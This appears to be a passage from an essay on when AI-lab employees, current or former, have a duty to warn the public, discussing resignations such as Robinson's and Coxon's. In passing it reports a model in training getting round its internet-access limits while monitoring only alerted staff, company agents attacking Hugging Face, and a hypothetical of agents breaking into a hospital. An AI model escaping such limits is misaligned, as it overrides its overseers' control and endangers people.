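Some services already work along these lines. Since 2015, the American non-profit Callisto has offered a matching system to students who have suffered sexual assault. Psst, a non-profit for people in technology and government, lets workers leave a concern in an encrypted online safe and can connect those whose concerns overlap. An AI insider could use Psst, but would be matched only if someone else left an overlapping concern. If ten engineers know of a defect and each has a 10 percent chance of using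 the service, the chance that two or more do is only 26 percent.

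## Whether former employees owe more or less than current staff

Letters, pledges and escrows mostly suit people who still work at the company. Jacob Coxon and David Robinson warned as they resigned, and Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders warned after they had left. Leaving changes nearly everything that a duty to warn depends on, but some of the changes strengthen the duty and others weaken it.

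| Factor | Current employee | Former employee | Whose duty to warn outsiders it strengthens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost still to be paid | Job, unvested shares, perhaps a visa | Reputation in the industry, a possible lawsuit | Former |
| Loyalty owed | Confidentiality, and a fair chance for managers to act | Confidentiality | Former, slightly |
| Freshness of knowledge | Current | Ages from the day of leaving | Current |
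| Continuing contribution | Still helps to build the systems | Only past work | Current |
| Influence inside | Some | Very little | Former |
| Credibility outside | Better on facts | Better on opinions | Depends on the warning |

How much the insider would lose by warning matters most. While the water-plant tester had her job, talking to the press would have given her 5 bad years, so on the proportional view she was free not to. If she resigns for other reasons while the danger remains, an interview might give her only 1 more. Ten times 1 is less than the 13 bad years her warning would avert, so she must give the interview. If she resigned in protest, she could reply that she has already sacrificed a great deal, which a colleague who left for a better-paid job could not. Hurka's suggestion that the multiplier k should rise with past sacrifices supports her, and if k rose from 10 to 15, the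 interview would be optional again.

Promises of confidentiality usually outlast the job, so they bind both current and former employees to some degree. Neither may publish the company's training methods to make a safety warning more vivid. A current employee also owes her managers an honest chance to fix the problem, but a former employee who tried the internal routes before leaving doesn't have to try them again.

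A current employee can use her influence inside the company instead of going public. If she can get a release delayed by arguing with the committee that decides on it, she should do that first. Once she leaves, she can only speak to outsiders or do nothing.

Outsiders may trust former staff more on matters of opinion because the company no longer pays them. Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had nothing left to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. Current employees are more credible on recent facts, such as what was in last week's test log.

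The duty is therefore often strongest just after people leave, when they have already taken most of the losses and their knowledge is still fresh.

### Whether leaving discharges the duty

A former employee might argue that she had a special duty to the public only while she worked at the company, and that having given up a good salary to leave, she now owes no more than any other citizen. This argument explains why nobody expects a former engineer to spend her life campaigning. But even if she owes only what any citizen does, she still knows what she learned there, so like the tester's flatmate she must write to a regulator if the risk to her is small.

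Another view, which follows from theories of complicity, is that leaving ends only an employee's future contribution. An unexplained departure also does little for the people at risk, because it looks like any other change of job. The company can replace her within weeks, and then has one fewer person worried about the danger.

The strongest argument that some former staff owe more than current staff concerns people who once vouched for a system. When someone publicly says a system is safe, others keep relying on that assurance after she leaves. American auditing standards reflect this. If an auditor learns of facts that existed when she signed her report on a company's accounts and would have changed it, she must take steps to stop people relying on the report, even if she has since resigned or been dismissed. Likewise, the man who wrote the misleading safety report about the tester's model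 must still tell its readers what he left out, because resigning doesn't correct the report.

### David Robinson and OpenAI's safety reports

Robinson's job was to help the public judge OpenAI's models. According to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*, he spent three and a half years at the company, oversaw the safety reports for 12 releases of its most advanced models, and helped draft the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI uses to decide whether a model is too risky to release. On 3 October 2026 he announced in *The Atlantic* that he had quit that week.

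He objected to OpenAI's practice of releasing systems, finding their faults and then strengthening the safeguards. He thought this made periodic failures inevitable, and that they were growing as the models improved. Besides the Hugging Face attack, he cited a later episode in which a model in training got round the limits on its internet access. Infobae's *Líder de seguridad de OpenAI renuncia y critica la cultura* (2026) reported that the monitoring system should have shut the model down automatically but only alerted staff.

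Robinson wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, which use layers of backup and slow planning so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). He also called for new science to ensure that more capable models make safe choices when nobody is watching. He thought new rules would not be enough because the fault lay in OpenAI's culture.

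According to Playtech's *Un lider OpenAI pleacă după 3 ani și jumătate*, he considered staying to fight for changes, but his team was so busy with the next model that it had little time for anything larger. He concluded that part of the pressure for safety had to come from outside.

Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* reports OpenAI's reply that it makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can "safely manage and secure", and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. It was also expanding its work with outside evaluators and improving live monitoring. Five days before Robinson's essay, OpenAI had cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests, which supports this reply, although a process that catches one unsafe model can still miss others.

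News coverage of Robinson's essay mentions no error in any of the 12 safety reports. If he knew of one, he would owe readers a specific correction, and an essay about culture would not be enough. But safety reports also give a general impression that a careful company stands behind the model. Robinson no longer believed that, and as the reports' lead author he was unusually well placed to say so. He probably had a modest duty to announce that he had lost confidence, which a short statement would have met. He went beyond that duty by writing a 1,270-word essay under his own name and hiring a public relations firm to handle the attention.

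### Jacob Coxon and two colleagues who agreed with him

Coxon had not publicly vouched for anything. He was a 27-year-old mathematician who worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from large amounts of text and other data, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He had moved to safety research only a week before he resigned on 8 September 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026).

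He wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly. He said many people at OpenAI did not grasp how much was at stake, while people at Anthropic understood the risks but thought they had to build the technology first because nobody else would be as careful. He added that executives and senior researchers used moderate language with the press and voiced their fears in private.

Coxon was fairly hopeful about agreements between American companies to control their pace. He thought preventing a global race might take expensive measures, such as a temporary ban on improving models' abilities. According to the Turkish translation of his posts in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, he asked researchers whether they really wanted to start training a superintelligent system without rigorously understanding its mind. He appealed to them to "call for different conditions," which did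 not require them to resign.

Coxon gave up less than many readers assumed. He left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity there would have vested, and he still held equity in OpenAI. His unvested shares were a much smaller loss than the vested equity Kokotajlo had expected to lose. Coxon also said he was leaving the industry, and the salaries he could have earned there were probably worth more than the shares.

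It is doubtful that he had a duty to speak. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that he worried about what the pressure to race would do later. *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* (Hindustan Times) reports that he rejects the label of whistleblower, saying he revealed no company secrets and only repeated in public what researchers tell each other. Fortune (2026) counted at least four earlier times since 2023 when more senior people had given much the same warning.

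Coxon did report one thing that outsiders couldn't easily check, that insiders were more frightened in private than they sounded in public. But he was an unknown researcher and had little reason to think that saying so would change anything. He was surprised when, within days, the heads of rival companies agreed that development should slow. Judged by what he could foresee, he did more than duty required.

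Two Anthropic employees confirmed his claim about private fears under their own names. Evan Hubinger, who also estimated the risk of extinction, wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", Nolan reported. Marks also said that researchers had no reliable way to align these systems, only methods that could nudge them towards better behaviour.

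On alignment, their posts were better evidence than Coxon's, because the person who leads the alignment team is in a much better position than a former pretraining researcher to say whether the team has a plan. The posts were also unhelpful to their employer, which was preparing to sell shares to the public.

Hubinger and Marks probably had a small duty to speak, and met it. Sceptics often dismiss such warnings as marketing, and senior staff could answer that charge better than anyone. They could also do so fairly safely, because Anthropic had supported "Pacing the Frontier" six weeks earlier. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, found the replies from serving staff more shocking than the resignation. Even if they were wrong to keep working there while believing this, it doesn't follow that they were wrong to speak, and silence would have made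 staying worse.

### Mrinank Sharma's letter

Mrinank Sharma led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team until 9 February 2026, when he posted the resignation letter he had shared with colleagues. He wrote that he was proud of his work but that the world was in peril from a "whole series of interconnected crises", of which AI was only one. Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the 'world is in peril'* quotes his statement that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". He planned to study poetry and, Tech Brew (2026) reported, to become "invisible".

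Sharma did not say which values the company had set aside, or when. A regulator who read the letter would not know what to ask Anthropic for. Zoë Hitzig, who left OpenAI the same week, specifically opposed advertising in ChatGPT. Readers could examine her argument that advertisers might exploit what people had confided to the chatbot, although OpenAI had already announced the policy.

Whether Sharma fell short depends on what he knew. If he had seen a test failure that managers hid, the letter was no substitute for reporting it. If he felt only a general unease, he had no specific danger to disclose and was free to write a personal farewell. Outsiders can't tell which is true, so condemning him would be unfair.

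The head of a safeguards team who says publicly that his employer struggles to live up to its values should expect questions. If an official asked what he meant, he would owe an hour of his time and an honest answer, even if the answer was that he had nothing specific in mind. Former staff are entitled to a private life, but those who leave with recent knowledge of a dangerous technology should at least remain easy for a regulator to find.

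### The case for staying to argue

Many careful people think they can do more good by staying and objecting in meetings than by leaving with a warning. *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, offers a good way to assess this. When an organisation gets worse, its members and customers can leave (exit) or complain in the hope of improving it (voice). Loyalty makes people slower to leave, which gives voice time to work.

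When people leave an organization, protest against its failings can weaken, because those who care most about quality are often the first to go. Hirschman thought the Nigerian railways stayed bad partly because the customers most likely to complain had switched to lorries.

Something similar may have happened at OpenAI. In August 2024, Kokotajlo estimated that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most tasks) were still there (Fortune, 2024). Jan Leike, who had co-led a team on controlling superintelligent AI, had resigned that May, complaining that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had struggled to get enough computing power. On leaving, he told the remaining staff that they could bring about the cultural change the company needed.

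Staff who stay can sometimes change company policy. Saunders recalls that the first draft of the Preparedness Framework did not say whether OpenAI would release a system that it knew posed the highest, "Critical", level of risk. He and several colleagues argued for a promise not to release systems at either of the top two levels unless the company could reduce the risk, and OpenAI made that promise. Outsiders could hardly have secured this change, because they hadn't seen the draft. But Saunders adds that many or all of the people who spoke up in that discussion have since left.

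Saunders had planned to leave OpenAI quietly, so as not to make trouble for colleagues who thought it worth staying, but he changed his mind when the company presented him with a non-disparagement agreement. His reason for leaving quietly was respectable, since managers may trust the remaining safety staff less after a public resignation. But a public resignation can also help those staff. Hirschman argued that complaints work better when managers know that the people complaining might leave, and managers who see staff leave quietly learn that losing them does little harm.

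The influence an insider has by staying can be measured on the same scale as a warning. Suppose the head of safety at the tester's company prevents 4 bad years of harm each year by arguing with managers, and expects to stay three more years. If she told the press about the water-plant results, she would avert 13 bad years but lose her job, and with it the 12 she would have prevented by staying. The net gain is only 1, so she is permitted to keep her job and not go to the press. A confidential report to a regulator would avert the same 13 bad years, with a one in five chance that the company identifies and dismisses her. On average she would lose 2.4 of the 12, for a net gain of 10.6. With k at 10, she must send the report unless she expects to lose more than about one bad year herself.

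Silence towards outsiders is therefore the better course only under fairly strict conditions:

1. She can name decisions that came out differently because of her.
2. The disclosure she is considering would really cost her that influence, and no safer disclosure would do.
3. Her arguments can reach the danger in time. Three years of patient persuasion won't stop a release in three weeks.
4. Her name doesn't reassure the public about something she knows to be false.

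The head of safety may have a promising argument for silence about next year's models while failing the third condition for this one.

### Noticing when staying has stopped working

Hirschman argued that when an organisation does growing harm that its members can't escape by leaving, each of them may become more convinced that she has to stay to prevent the worst. The worse the organisation behaves, the stronger her reason to stay becomes. He had in mind American officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War but did not resign. He also noted that the government could tolerate an official dissenter because everyone knew in advance what he would say.

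A safety researcher may keep finding reasons to stay as the releases become more reckless, while her managers listen politely to her objections and schedule the launch anyway. Saunders gives useful warning signs: managers withhold important information from her or isolate her from power, nobody corrects bad decisions, and nobody seriously considers the alternatives. He thinks the safest default is then to leave. But leaving silently would not help the people at risk, so she would also have to ask what she should tell them.

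Feelings are a poor guide here, since Shaya Zarkesh recognised his own motivated reasoning only after he had left Anthropic. It helps to set a test beforehand. The head of safety could write down in January that she will go to a regulator if managers withhold failing results from the release committee and don't correct the record within a week of her complaint. If this happens in June and she is inclined to stay silent, she has to explain to herself why the rule no longer applies. Every six months, she should also list what she has changed. If the list contains only meetings she attended, she no longer has a case for staying silent.

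An employee can also learn from a blunt refusal. The Decoder reported that when OpenAI employees raised concerns about the company's Pentagon contracts, Sam Altman told them, about military operations, "You don't get to weigh in on that." An employee who had stayed to influence how the military used the technology learned that he would not give her a say, though the remark doesn't show that he ignored staff about safety tests.

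Employees can still have influence after they leave. Joe Benton, for example, moved from Anthropic's safety team to METR, an outside evaluator, in late August 2026. A former employee in such a job can use what she knows about testing without revealing her old employer's secrets, and she no longer depends on its managers for a salary.

### How long the duty lasts

A former employee's knowledge becomes more out of date every month. Suppose the tester has left, but the company still sells the model and could still fix it. Suppose also that a warning on the day she leaves would avert 13 bad years, and that this number halves every six months as the company replaces the model and other people discover the old one's faults. A warning after t months would then avert 13 × ½^(t/6) bad years. Giving an interview would cause her 1 bad year, sending a confidential letter would cause her 0.1, and k is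 10.

| Months since she left | Bad years averted | Press interview | Confidential letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 | Required | Required |
| 2 | 10.3 | Required | Required |
| 6 | 6.5 | Optional | Required |
| 12 | 3.3 | Optional | Required |
| 24 | 0.8 | Optional | Optional |

In this example, the former employee's duty to speak to the press ends after a little more than two months, and her duty to write to the regulator ends after about 22 months. The figures are invented, but it is reasonable for the more burdensome duty to expire first.

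Some of what a former employee knows goes out of date faster than the rest. A measurement of what one model can do may be useless once the company withdraws the model. An instruction to hide failing results matters as long as the managers who gave it are in charge. Impressions of a company's culture fall in between, and a single event can make them out of date. Coxon had left OpenAI by about May 2026, before its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, so his description of attitudes there may no longer have been accurate in September. A former employee who gives a warning should say when she last had access to what she describes.

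An old fact can also become important again. Suppose an engineer left in 2025 knowing that the company had ignored complaints about weak monitoring, and she reasonably judged that little would come of it. If the company's AI agents later break into a hospital and the company says nobody could have foreseen this, she has evidence to the contrary. Her duty to tell investigators returns, possibly stronger than before.

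The duty that comes from vouching lasts longest, because it depends on whether people still rely on the assurance, however long ago its author left. If a company still cites a misleading safety report in a sales brochure three years later, the former employee who wrote it still has a duty to correct it.

Waiting until the duty lapses does not excuse a former employee. If the tester says nothing for two years because she finds the letter awkward to write, her information may be worthless by then, and she no longer has to send it. But she had a duty for most of that time and didn't fulfill it, so she owes an explanation to anyone the warning would have protected.
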